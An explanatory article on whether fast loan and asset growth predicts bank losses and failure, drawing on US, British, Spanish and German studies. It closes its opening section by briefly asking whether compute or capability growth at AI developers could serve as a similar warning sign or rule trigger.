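# Rapid balance-sheet growth as an early warning of bank distress, and whether growth in AI development can serve the same purpose

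## What are leading indicators, and what does growth mean for a bank?

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the trouble it is used to predict. Bank supervisors, the public officials who check that banks can repay their depositors, track many such measures, including growth. Banks that expand their lending unusually fast tend to suffer larger losses some years later, and some fail. US rules also limit how fast a weak bank may expand. Companies that develop artificial intelligence grow too, by different measures, which raises the question of whether fast growth there could give a comparable warning.

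### A small bank in numbers

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). OpenStax's *The Role of Banks* defines the difference as net worth, which bankers call equity or capital. Most of a bank's assets are loans to customers, and the rest are mainly cash and securities such as government bonds. Deposits are liabilities because the bank owes that money to its depositors.

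ProtoBank, the teaching example in UNC School of Law's *Understanding a Bank Through Its Financial Statements* (2024), has $10 billion of assets. The first column below scales it down to $100 million and merges the smaller items. The other two columns continue the example with invented figures, in which the bank grows fast for a year and then some of its loans go bad.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
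|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and other assets | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Securities | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Loans | 65 | 91 | 87 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **126** | **123** |
| Deposits | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| Other borrowing | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Equity | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| **Total liabilities and equity** | **100** | **126** | **123** |
| Capital ratio (equity / total assets) | 8.0% | 7.1% | 4.9% |

In year 2 the bank adds $26 million to its loans of $65 million. Its loan growth, the percentage change in lending alone, is 40%. Its asset growth, the percentage change in everything it owns, is 26%. The two rates can differ by much more. A bank that buys bonds with new deposits has asset growth but no loan growth. Both rates also need a stated period. This example uses one year, while *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a study of US bank failures since 1863, measures asset growth over three years.

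The new loans need funding, but depositors bring in only $5 million, so the bank borrows another $20 million elsewhere and keeps $1 million of profit. The borrowed money is noncore funding, which is costlier and less stable than ordinary deposits. It includes wholesale borrowing, which comes from other financial firms, and brokered deposits, which middlemen place with banks for savers. ProtoBank pays 4% a year on its other borrowing, against 2.4% on interest-bearing deposits. Noncore lenders are also quicker to withdraw their money when a bank looks risky, according to *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Definitions of noncore funding vary. For the years since 1959, Correia and colleagues also count time deposits, which savers commit for a set term, so their noncore figures are higher than they would be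 if they counted only borrowing.

Equity absorbs a bank's losses, and the capital ratio expresses it as a share of assets. At 8%, the bank can lose 8% of its assets before its equity is gone and further losses fall on depositors, other lenders or the deposit insurer. In year 2 the ratio falls to 7.1% even though the bank makes a profit and no borrower has missed a payment. UNC School of Law describes a yearly profit of 1% of assets as historically respectable for a bank. A bank that starts with a capital ratio of 8%, earns that much and pays no dividend can grow by 12.5% without lowering its ratio (if assets start at 100, equity rises from 8 to 9, and 9 / 112.5 is 8%). Faster growth lowers the ratio unless shareholders put in new money.

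Regulators also compute the ratio against risk-weighted assets, in which the safest government bonds count for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. Moving money from those bonds into loans lowers this version of the ratio even if total assets don't change.

In year 3, borrowers who owe the bank $8 million stop paying. Their debts become non-performing loans, meaning the borrower has stopped paying or is seriously late. The managers expect to recover half, so they book a loan-loss provision of $4 million, an expense taken now for losses they expect later. The provision goes into an allowance, a reserve that accountants subtract from loans on the balance sheet, so loans fall from $91 million to $87 million. The bank made $1 million of other profit, so the provision leaves it with a $3 million loss. That loss reduces equity by a third and pushes the capital ratio below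 5%.

That last figure depends on how much the managers expect to recover. If they had expected to recover everything, they would have booked no provision, equity would have reached $10 million, and the capital ratio would have risen to 7.9%, even with the same borrowers in arrears. Some provisions also do not indicate trouble. Of the $25 million in provisions that ProtoBank books in a year, $10 million only keeps the allowance in line with a larger stock of loans.

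### Leading and lagging indicators

Loan growth is the leading indicator in this story because it jumps in year 2, while profits and repayments still look fine. In a research brief on their bank failure data, Correia, Luck and Verner also call unsustainable growth a leading indicator of later trouble.

The capital ratio is a lagging indicator, meaning that it moves during or after the trouble. It slips in year 2, but falls sharply only once the managers have recognised the losses. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticises capital measures at real banks for the same lag. Problems with a bank's assets, earnings or management typically appear before its capital falls. Of the 295 banks that failed between January 2006 and September 2010, 25 failed without first dropping into any of the categories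 that US rules reserve for banks short of capital.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. Non-performing loans lag the lending decisions that produced them, often by years, but they rise before a bank fails. A supervisor who wants to prevent bad loans needs an earlier measure than one who wants to close a failing bank in time.

### Why early signals bring more false alarms

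Turning a measure into a warning requires a threshold, such as flagging every bank whose loans grew by more than 25% last year. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, which are flagged cases where no trouble follows. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), a paper on early warning indicators (EWIs) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, gives a British example. It uses the credit-to-GDP gap, which tracks how far lending in a whole economy has risen above its long-run trend relative to output. A threshold of 9 gave warning within the three years before each of Britain's two banking crises since 1980, in 1991 and 2007, but also gave some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 it misses the 2007 crisis. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. The precise numbers deserve little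 trust because they are fitted to only two crises, but the trade-off is general.

This trade-off is worse for early signals than for late ones. After a burst of lending, a bank may still avoid failure because it raises capital, tightens its standards, sells itself to a stronger rival or turns out to have chosen its borrowers well. Many more sound banks therefore show rapid lending growth than show a late signal such as heavy losses.

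The rarity of failure makes matters worse. In the data of Correia and colleagues for 1959 to 2024, about 0.34% of banks fail in a given year. Their model combines measures of solvency, noncore funding, growth and the state of the economy. A forecaster who uses it and tolerates flagging 10% of the banks that will survive can catch 92% of those that will fail within a year. Applied to 10,000 banks, those rates give:

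| | Fails within a year | Survives the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 997 | 1,028 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 8,969 | 8,972 |
| Total | 34 | 9,966 | 10,000 |

The forecaster misses only three failures, which is very good, but 97% of the banks it flags survive the year. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged bank. Having examiners phone a thousand banks is cheap, but freezing lending at that many would be expensive.

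### What the AUC measures

Each threshold gives a different mix of correct warnings and false alarms, so researchers usually score a signal across all thresholds with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) explains that an uninformative signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

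The AUC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failed bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Suppose two banks that later failed had grown by 40% and 12%, and three that survived had grown by 5%, 10% and 25%. That makes six pairs of a failed bank and a survivor. The failed bank grew faster in every pair except 12% and 25%, so the AUC of growth in this sample is 5/6, or about 0.83.

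For the modern sample, Correia and colleagues' model scores 0.953 for failures within one year, 0.889 within three years and 0.831 within five, so it performs less well over longer periods. These scores are for all the model's inputs combined and don't measure how well growth alone predicts failure. Even the five-year score is high for the field, where attempts to predict national financial crises from growth in credit and asset prices typically score between 0.65 and 0.75.

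The AUC does not depend on how rare failure is, so a model can score 0.95 even when 97% of the banks it flags are false alarms. A longer horizon also includes more failures, about 1.5% of banks within five years against 0.34% within one, which by itself makes each flag more likely to be correct. But to catch the same share of failures further ahead, a supervisor usually has to flag more sound banks, and this is the sense in which early signals bring more false alarms.

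### Intervention ladders and the two roles of growth

An intervention ladder is a set of restrictions that grow more severe as a firm's condition worsens. Its designers choose a measure of that condition and set thresholds in advance, each with its own consequences. A sound firm faces no special limits. A weaker firm must submit a recovery plan and accept some restrictions, and the authorities take over or close the weakest firms. Setting the steps beforehand gives officials less room to delay. Congress enacted the US ladder for banks, called prompt corrective action, in 1991, after critics had faulted regulators for acting too late in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Its steps depend on capital ratios, and GAO counts five categories, from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized.

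Such a system can use growth as a warning signal or restrict it by rule. In the first case, an examiner sees that the example bank's assets grew by 26% in year 2 and decides to look through its loan files. The growth itself breaks no rule, and if the files are in order, nothing further happens. As an example of the second, the prompt corrective action statute has a clause headed "Asset growth restricted" (in the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile), which requires an undercapitalized bank to keep its average total assets in each calendar quarter under a ceiling.

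The statute restricts a bank's growth only when its capital is low. A well-capitalized bank can expand by 26% or 60% without triggering this clause, even if its examiner is worried.

Evidence that growth is a useful warning sign doesn't show that limiting growth is useful, and evidence for a limit doesn't show that growth is a good warning sign. Fast growth might predict failure very well, yet limiting it might achieve little because the bad loans would already be on the books. A limit might help a weak bank, by stopping its managers from gambling with insured deposits to recover their losses, even if growth predicted nothing among banks in general. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a false alarm wastes a week of an examiner's time, while restricting a sound bank deprives borrowers of loans they would have repaid. Finally, a bank has little reason to hide its growth if an examiner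 will only ask questions about it, but more reason if growth is penalized.

When growth or size does trigger a rule, the trigger can take several forms. A level trigger applies once a quantity reaches a fixed amount, such as $10 billion in bank assets. A step trigger applies each time the quantity has grown by a set multiple since the last check, for example if examiners had to return whenever a bank doubled in size. A rate trigger applies when the quantity grows faster than a set pace, say 25% a year. The example bank would set off that rate trigger in year 2, while still far too small for the level trigger.

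### Growth at an AI developer

People who worry about an AI developer's products are interested in growth in training compute, effective compute and capability, rather than growth in the company's balance sheet. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute adjusts that number for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give roughly equal capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, a training run of the same size that uses it counts double. Capability is what the finished model can do, which testers estimate by giving it tasks. Compute is an input, somewhat as money lent is for a bank, and capability is the result.

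Bank supervisors know what they are trying to predict, because a failed bank closes on a known date and leaves a measurable loss. For an AI developer, someone must first define trouble, which might mean a dangerous ability that nobody expected or safety work that has fallen behind the models it is supposed to cover. The two roles of growth then raise separate questions. The first is whether unusually fast growth in compute or capability precedes such trouble early enough, and with few enough false alarms, to be worth acting on. The second is whether a rule should restrict that growth, whether or not it predicts anything.

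## How well does fast growth predict bank failure, and how far ahead?

The main evidence comes from *Failing Banks*, which Correia and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. The June 2025 working paper covers 37,361 US banks, of which 5,120 failed. The data include 14,152 national banks (those with a federal charter) from 1863 to 1941 and 23,209 commercial banks of all kinds from 1959 to 2024. About 3,700 banks operated in both periods and are counted twice. The early data omit banks with state charters, which tended to be smaller.

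A bank counts as failed in the early data when the federal regulator appoints a receiver to take it over, and in the modern data when the authorities close it and either sell it or wind it up. A troubled bank that finds a buyer before then counts as a survivor, so the number of failures understates how many banks got into difficulty.

Most bank failures happened because losses had built up, often over several years, which leaves time for a warning. Correia and colleagues find little sign that depositors ran on healthy banks at random, which no balance-sheet measure could have predicted. Runs were common before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s. Between 1880 and 1934, deposits fell by 14% on average between a failing bank's last financial statement and its closure. But the researchers could predict failures with large withdrawals about as well as failures in general. Receivers also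 recovered only 52% of the book value of the failed banks' assets on average, which suggests that most of these banks were insolvent anyway. Even if failure itself destroyed a fifth of a bank's value, which is an extreme assumption, runs on solvent banks would explain at most 22% of failures in that period.

### The boom before the failure

To see what happens in those years, Correia and colleagues use an event study, which lines banks up by the time left until an event instead of by calendar date. They take only banks that failed, and only the last ten years of each. They then estimate

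log(assets of bank *b*, *j* years before failure) = α*_b_* + β*_j_* + error,

with assets adjusted for inflation. The term α*_b_* absorbs each bank's own size, so that a large bank and a small one can share the same regression. The term β*_j_* is the average path that the failing banks follow. The researchers set it to zero ten years before failure, so its value at three years before failure measures how much the typical failing bank had grown since then.

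The assets of failing banks grew by 34% in real terms between ten and three years before failure, then shrank over the last two years. Lending accounted for most of the growth, while cash and securities grew more slowly. The same rise and fall appears among banks that failed outside banking crises, so it isn't only a by-product of national booms that end in crisis. The pattern is much stronger in the modern data than in the early data, and strongest in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis.

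Loans go bad after the period of fast growth. In the modern data, non-performing loans rise by 10 percentage points over the five years before failure, and the ratio of equity to assets falls by 8 points as failure approaches.

The 34% growth over seven years comes to about 4% a year. That is similar to the pace of the average bank in the modern data, which grew by about 14% in real terms over three years. The comparison is rough, because the 34% pools both eras and the modern boom was larger. But the event study can't establish that failing banks grew faster than others, because its regression includes no surviving banks.

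In their post on Liberty Street Economics, the same researchers write that failing banks outgrew their peers until three years before failure. *Bank Failures and the Source of Strength Doctrine* (Bouvatier, Brei and Yang, 2014) reports that banks that failed around the 2008 crisis expanded their lending by an average of 36.9% a year from 2001 to 2007, compared with 13.9% at other banks. The failed banks' loan growth was 38% five or more years before failure and had fallen to −12% by the time they closed.

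The usual signs of weakness, such as capital ratios, profits and non-performing loans, deteriorated only one or two years before these banks failed. The average equity ratio was still 10% two years before failure and had fallen to 2% at failure. Bouvatier and colleagues also modelled failures from 2006 to 2010 and found that banks whose loans had grown faster three to five years earlier were more likely to fail, even after controlling for capital, bad loans, earnings, funding and local house prices.

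These differences are much larger than one would expect from the event study, but they come from a single boom and crisis. More than a third of the failures from 2008 to 2010 were in Georgia, Florida and Illinois. Young banks can also skew average growth rates, because their loans can double from almost nothing.

### How the signal changes with the horizon

A fairer test is to take all banks, including those that survived, and see which ones go on to fail. Correia and colleagues do this by sorting banks into fifths by how much their assets changed over the past three years. They then estimate how much more likely banks in each fifth are to fail than banks in the middle fifth. Their regression controls for each bank's income, noncore funding and age, as well as national economic growth and inflation. They leave out banks less than three years old.

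The table gives the results for 1959 to 2024, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference from the middle fifth that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Asset growth over the past three years | Fails within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | +0.13* | +0.40* | +0.56* |
| Second fifth | −0.06 | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Middle fifth (comparison group) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
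| Fourth fifth | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.22* |
| Fastest fifth | −0.07 | +0.24 | +0.80* |
| *Average failure rate, all banks* | *0.34%* | *0.97%* | *1.5%* |

Over one year, the fastest-growing banks are no more likely to fail than banks in the middle. Over three years, their risk is 0.24 percentage points higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The difference is clear only over five years, at 0.80 points. Its size is still uncertain, and with a standard error of 0.34, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points.

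An extra 0.80 points is large relative to the 1.5% average, but it is a weak signal. If the fifths were otherwise alike, the table would imply that about 1.2% of banks in the middle fifth and 2.0% in the fastest fifth fail within five years. A supervisor who flagged the whole fastest fifth would then catch about 27% of failures, compared with 20% from flagging a fifth of all banks at random. About 98 of every 100 flagged banks would still be open five years later.

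Low income combined with heavy reliance on noncore funding is a stronger signal. In the modern data, a bank in the worst 5% on both measures has a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with an average of about 1%.

The regression probably understates how well growth alone predicts failure, because it controls for noncore funding, which fast-growing banks often use to expand. Its estimate for growth therefore measures only what growth adds to knowing how a bank funds itself. Correia and colleagues find that in unadjusted failure rates across both eras, fast-growing banks do have a higher risk of failing within three years.

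### Why shrinking banks are also at risk

The slowest-growing fifth of banks is riskier at every horizon. Many of these banks are shrinking, and the researchers suggest that low growth often means a bank is already failing. A failing bank writes off loans, loses customers and sells assets to raise cash.

This helps explain why the meaning of growth depends on when someone measures it. Suppose a bank's assets rise from 100 to 150 between seven and four years before it fails, then fall to 130 one year before failure. Four years before failure, its three-year growth is 50%, which would place it among the fastest growers. One year before failure, its three-year growth is −13%, which puts it in the slowest fifth, since fewer than one bank in ten in the modern data shrinks that much over three years.

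Regulation may add to the effect. Bouvatier and colleagues point out that a US bank close to failure will rarely have high loan growth, because regulators restrict its expansion as its capital falls. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, since slow-growing banks were also the most likely to fail before 1934, when the present rules didn't exist.

Correia and colleagues describe fast-growing banks and the fastest-shrinking banks as the most likely to fail within a horizon of three to five years. In their regression, the slowest-growing fifth of banks still has the larger extra risk of failure at three years, and the fastest-growing fifth overtakes it only at five years.

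Sorting banks into fifths by growth reveals the higher risk at both ends. A straight-line model, in which each extra point of growth adds the same amount of risk, would show little relation because the two ends would largely cancel out. A supervisor who used a single cut-off for high growth would similarly miss the banks that boomed some years ago and have since begun to shrink.

British evidence shows the same reversal. Logan (2001), in *The United Kingdom’s small banks’ crisis of the early 1990s*, studied 92 small and medium-sized banks around the closure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in July 1991. The closure, which followed a fraud, prompted large depositors to withdraw money from smaller banks. Within three years, about a quarter of the banks in that part of the market had failed, counting those that received emergency support from the Bank of England.

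Logan found that low loan growth in the quarter before the closure was one of several signs of coming failure, along with poor profits and a shortage of liquid assets. In figures from before the recession, the best longer-term indicator was rapid loan growth at the peak of the late-1980s boom. The sample is small, with perhaps two dozen failures, and again covers one cycle. But it comes from a different country and an earlier crisis than the US evidence for 2008, and the order of events is the same.

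### A modern signal

The link between fast growth and later failure is much harder to detect before the Second World War. Over 1863 to 1934 as a whole, the fastest-growing fifth of banks was 0.08 percentage points less likely than the middle fifth to fail within one year, 0.04 points less likely within three years and 0.09 points more likely within five. None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The slowest-growing fifth was 2.12 points more likely than the middle fifth to fail within five years. On average, 4.1% of banks failed within five years during this period.

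Correia and colleagues also fit separate models to shorter periods, using more detail from the old accounts, such as the ratio of loans to assets. The table compares the fastest-growing fifth of banks with the middle fifth in each period, and repeats the modern result. Units and asterisks are as before.

| Period | Fails within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Average five-year failure rate |
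|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–1904 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 1.6% |
| 1914–1928 | −0.13 | −0.67* | −1.30* | 5.3% |
| 1929–1934 | −0.81* | −1.92* | −2.49* | 12% |
| 1959–2024 | −0.07 | +0.24 | +0.80* | 1.5% |

From 1914 to 1934, the fastest-growing national banks had a lower risk of failure, other things equal, than those with mid-range growth. A supervisor in 1925 who sent examiners to the fastest-growing banks would therefore have sent them to safer ones.

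The researchers suggest several reasons why the boom before failure has become stronger. Restrictions on opening branches once limited banks' expansion, and national banks faced limits on property lending, a common source of large booms. Modern banks can also raise noncore funding quickly, for instance through deposit brokers. Deposit insurance and the expectation of rescue may also have encouraged them to take more risk.

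The failures of the 1920s were concentrated among small rural banks in farming states, where crop and land prices had collapsed. According to earlier research that Correia and colleagues cite, failures were highest in the states where farmland had expanded most during the First World War. These failures also followed a boom, but the boom was in a region's farms, and a measure of a bank's own growth over the past three years could easily miss it.

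The connection between growth and failure varies with what banks may lend against, how they can fund themselves and who bears the losses. The evidence for using growth as a warning comes from banks after 1959 and relies heavily on the two waves of failures in the 1980s and after 2008.

### No claim that growth causes failure

Correia and colleagues treat growth, like income and funding, as a signal in a bank's accounts that the business may be in trouble. They "do not take a stand on the causal relation" between their measures and failure. They do argue that insolvency is the primary cause of most failures, but that claim is about losses rather than growth.

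They have good reason to be careful, because these measures affect one another. Expensive funding reduces a bank's profits, and a bank with low profits may be able to get only expensive funding. Fast growth may itself do harm by leading a bank to lend to worse borrowers, but reckless managers or a local property boom might cause both the fast growth and the bad loans. A cap on growth would prevent losses that come from expanding too fast, but reckless managers could still make bad loans under it.

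### What growth adds to other information

Supervisors see a bank's growth alongside its profits, its funding and the state of the economy, so growth is useful to them to the extent that it improves predictions based on that other information. The next table gives the AUC for predicting failure within one year as Correia and colleagues add information to the model. Every version includes the bank's age.

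| Information in the model | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency measure | 0.684 | 0.949 |
| Noncore funding | 0.802 | 0.846 |
| Both, and how they combine | 0.823 | 0.954 |
| The same, plus growth and economic conditions | 0.864 | 0.953 |

In the modern data, the bank's income relative to its assets accounts for almost all the predictive power, and adding growth and economic conditions makes no notable difference. The last version covers about 43,000 fewer observations, which is enough to explain the fall in the score from 0.954 to 0.953, so the fall doesn't mean that the extra information does harm.

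The early data show a bigger gain, from 0.823 to 0.864, but fast growth can hardly be the reason, since its estimated effect there is close to zero. The gain more likely comes from shrinking banks and the state of the economy. It also mostly disappears when the model predicts later failures using only the data available at the time. In that test, which starts with the first ten years of data and adds a year at each step, the score rises only from 0.846 to 0.851.

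A year before a modern bank fails, it is usually already losing money, so knowing that it grew quickly five years earlier adds little to a forecast. Supervisors usually decide when a modern bank closes, and Correia and colleagues suggest that delays in that process make failure easier to predict. If a bank stays open for a year after its losses become obvious, any model that uses income can easily predict its failure, which makes late signs look even better compared with growth.

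Growth should be more useful five years before failure, when the losses have yet to appear. But the researchers report three-year and five-year scores only for the model with every variable included, so how much growth adds at five years is unknown. The evidence for an early signal therefore rests on the regression's 0.80-point estimate, which has a wide margin of error, and on the studies of particular crises.

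### False alarms in the full model

Even the complete model, which combines income, funding, growth and economic conditions, produces mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 modern banks, with 0.34% failing in a year, the model flagged 92% of the banks that failed and 10% of those that survived, so only about 3% of the flagged banks failed.

The model is less accurate in the early data, where it catches only 67% of failures at the same false-alarm rate. Yet about 5% of its flags would be correct, because failures were more than twice as common.

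A supervisor can get a better ratio of hits to false alarms by flagging fewer banks. Correia and colleagues report the model's rates for both at several cut-offs, each a predicted probability of failure within one year. Their rates give the following results for 10,000 modern banks, of which 34 fail.

| Flag banks with a predicted risk above | Failures caught (of 34) | Surviving banks flagged | Share of flagged banks that fail |
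|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 1,435 | 2% |
| 2% | 30 | 548 | 5% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

At the strictest of these cut-offs, nearly a third of the flagged banks fail, but the model misses half of all failures. These rates are probably slightly better than they would be on new data, because the researchers calculated them on the same failures they used to build the model. However, the AUC drops only from 0.953 to 0.945 when the model predicts unseen years.

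The better ratio also comes with less warning, because the model's most confident predictions are about banks whose losses are already visible. Logan saw the same problem with the signs of weakness he found in British banks just before the crisis of 1991. He wrote that regulators may have been able to do little more than limit the scale of the problems, because the signs came so soon before the failures. He turned to loan growth in the preceding boom because he wanted an indicator that would have given regulators time to act.

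## Which kinds of growth are followed by loan losses?

Most banks that make bad loans survive, so studies of bank failure miss much of the damage that can follow fast growth. Studies of loan losses, profits and share prices cover many more cases, enough to compare different kinds of growth.

### Share returns after fast loan growth

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, compared how shares in listed US banks performed from 1973 to 2014. Shares in the quarter of banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years did significantly worse over the next three years than shares in the quarter whose lending had grown slowest.

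Their March 2016 working paper covers 664 banks, each with assets of more than $2 billion in 2013 prices. About 200 of them appear in a typical year. Each year the researchers ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years, split them into four equal groups, and measured what shareholders earned afterwards. Their regressions compare banks only within the same year, so a good or bad year for all bank shares doesn't affect the result.

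The table shows how far each quartile's return differed from that of the slowest-growing quartile, in percentage points a year over the next three years. The right-hand column compares each bank with itself at times of slower and faster growth. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Loan growth over the past three years | Compared with slow-growing banks | Compared with the same bank when it grew slowly |
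|---|---|---|
| Second-slowest quarter | −2.9 | −4.7 |
| Second-fastest quarter | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Fastest quarter | −7.4 | −10.9 |

The estimates in the right-hand column are possible because many banks move between fast and slow growth. Of the 596 banks in these regressions, 256 spent time in both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing quarter of banks, so the result can't come only from a permanent difference between reckless banks and careful ones.

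A gap of 7.4 points a year adds up to more than 22 points over three years. Some of it could reflect other features of fast-growing banks, such as their size, their share price relative to book value, or their recent share performance. Fahlenbrach and colleagues therefore also compared each bank with others that were similar in these respects, which reduced the gap to 4.3 points a year, or about 13 points over three years. The abstract of the March 2016 version reports an adjusted difference of more than twelve percentage points, but the abstract of the published article gives no figure.

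Much of this adjusted gap comes from the slow-growing banks, which beat similar banks by 0.20 points a month. The fast-growing banks trailed similar banks by 0.16 points a month, or about 2 points a year. That figure, rather than the full gap, shows how a fast-growing bank compares with an ordinary one.

Banks that grew fast were also more likely to see their share price collapse, defined as a three-year return among the worst 5% in the sample, or a loss of at least 30% a year. The chance of a collapse was almost 6 percentage points higher for the fastest-growing quarter of banks than for the slowest-growing quarter. Over a single year there was no clear difference, which fits the delay between growth and failure that Correia and colleagues found.

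These averages are a poor guide to any one bank's returns. When the researchers left out the effect of the year, three-year asset growth explained less than 1% of the variation in later returns. Fast growers briefly did better than slow growers around the turn of the century. The pattern also depends on size, since the researchers did not find it among listed banks below the $2 billion cut-off. Poor returns are also different from failure, and only 22 of the 664 banks left the stock market through bankruptcy or liquidation.

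### Profits and provisions

Fahlenbrach and colleagues also examined the banks' accounts, because a falling share price shows that investors were disappointed but doesn't show that loans went bad. The next table gives the difference between the fastest-growing and slowest-growing quarters of banks, in percentage points. Year 0 is the last of the three years over which the researchers measured growth, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

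| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | *Average, all banks* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | +0.21* | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.16* | *0.77%* |
| Loan-loss provisions as a share of loans | −0.38* | −0.14* | +0.06 | +0.17* | *0.68%* |

At the end of the growth period (year 0), the fast-growing banks have higher profits and lower provisions than the slow-growing ones. Three years later the reverse is true, and the fast-growing banks' provisions are higher by about a quarter of the average bank's provisions. A supervisor who checked only profits and provisions in year 0 would have wrongly singled out the slow-growing banks as riskier.

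The slowest quarter is an imperfect comparison group because it probably includes banks still recovering from earlier losses. Their provisions fall as they recover, which makes the fast-growing banks seem to get worse by comparison. This can't easily explain the whole reversal, because by year 3 the fastest quarter also sets aside more than the two middle quarters, by roughly 0.10 and 0.15 points. The paper doesn't test whether those smaller differences are significant.

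Professional analysts were also too optimistic. In year 0 they expected long-term earnings growth to be 1.9 percentage points a year higher at the fastest-growing banks than at the slowest. A revised version from September 2016 estimates that, relative to their forecasts for slow growers, their forecasts for fast growers were too high by 1.6% of current earnings one year ahead and 6% three years ahead.

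### Loans, other assets and mergers

Growth in total assets predicts poor returns almost as well as loan growth does. The banks whose assets had grown fastest returned 6.1 percentage points a year less than those whose assets had grown slowest. But loans make up most of a bank's assets, so the two measures usually rise together.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues separated loan growth from growth in other assets by ranking the banks on each and putting both rankings into one regression. The banks with the fastest loan growth trailed by 7.7 points a year, while those with the fastest growth in other assets were 0.7 points ahead, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Other assets include cash, securities, and newer lines of business such as securities dealing and insurance.

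On average, then, poor returns followed growth in lending rather than other kinds of growth. But other growth isn't always safe. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had grown largely by buying securities.

Banks can also add loans by buying another bank. To measure a bank's own lending, the researchers subtracted the loans it had acquired:

own loan growth = (loans this year − loans acquired this year) / loans last year − 1.

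If a bank's loans rise from $100 million to $130 million and $20 million of the increase comes from an acquisition, its loans grow 30% in total but 10% excluding the acquired loans.

Over 1978 to 2014, the quarter of banks whose own lending grew fastest trailed the quarter whose own lending grew slowest by 6.4 points a year. Banks that had grown most by merger trailed banks without mergers by 3.7 points a year. After fast growth in own lending, profits fell and provisions rose, much as in the table above. Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not find the same deterioration after heavy merger growth, so the acquired loans do not seem to have been the problem. An examiner who sees a bank's lending jump by 30% should therefore begin by asking how much of the increase came from loans the bank made itself.

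### Losses outside recessions

Recessions seem to explain only part, perhaps a third, of the gap in returns between the fastest- and slowest-growing banks. Fast lending often comes before a recession, and recessions turn good loans bad, so a fast-growing bank could do worse simply because it has more loans outstanding when the economy turns. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this by dropping every return that overlapped even partly with a US recession. The fastest growers still trailed the slowest by 4.8 percentage points a year over the following three years, compared with 7.4 points in the full sample.

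A local boom could have a similar effect without showing up in national figures. From 1986 to 1988, for example, between 41% and 52% of the fastest-growing quarter of banks were in the Northeast. When the researchers ranked each bank only against others in its region, the gap was still 5.6 points a year. But they divided the country into just four regions, and the South included Texas as well as Georgia and Florida, where many of the failures after 2008 occurred. This check therefore can't rule out the effects of booms in a single state or city.

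### How long losses take to appear

Evidence from other countries also points to a delay of several years. *Loan growth and riskiness of banks* (Foos, Norden and Weber, 2010) studied more than 16,000 banks in 16 major countries between 1997 and 2007. After abnormally fast loan growth, banks' provisions rose over the next three years and their capital ratios fell. A 2007 version of the paper, covering more than 10,000 banks in 14 countries, found that provisions peaked three years after the growth. Its data end in 2005, so the 2008 crisis can't explain that result.

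The typical fast-growing bank did not earn extra interest to make up for its additional bad loans. Foos and colleagues found that faster loan growth led to lower relative interest income, and that interest income adjusted for risk also fell.

Two studies of Spanish banks found similar or slightly longer delays. *Credit Risk in Two Institutional Regimes* (Salas and Saurina, 2002) and *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation* (Jiménez and Saurina, 2006) linked rapid loan growth to more problem loans three to four years later. Unusually fast growth also raised later problem loans by more than unusually slow growth reduced them.

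*The winner's curse* (Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht, 2015), a study of German banks for Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reports that Jiménez and Saurina could forecast Spanish bank failures two to four years ahead from ordinary loan growth. The study found a different result in its German data and concluded that the definition of excessive growth matters a great deal.

### How fast is too fast?

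Suppose two banks each had $100 million of loans a year ago. Bank A's loans have grown by 20% a year for many years, including the past year. Bank B's loans had been growing by 3% a year but grew by 12% in the past year. Lending at the average bank grew by 5% over the same year.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans now ($ million) | 120 | 112 |
| Loans now if the bank had kept to its usual pace | 120 | 103 |
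| Raw growth | 20% | 12% |
| Growth above the average bank | 15 points | 7 points |
| Loans above the bank's own trend | 0% | 8.7% |

Raw growth is the simplest measure, but what counts as fast depends on inflation and the state of the economy. Growth relative to other banks adjusts for both. Foos and colleagues used roughly this measure, subtracting the growth of all lending in a bank's country from the bank's own loan growth. Bank A looks more worrying on either measure.

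The gap between a bank's loans and its own trend identifies only Bank B. Such a gap can reveal a sudden change of strategy at a bank that is still growing at an unremarkable rate. But because it measures only departures from the bank's usual growth, Bank A's gap will be zero even if the bank has been lending too freely for ten years.

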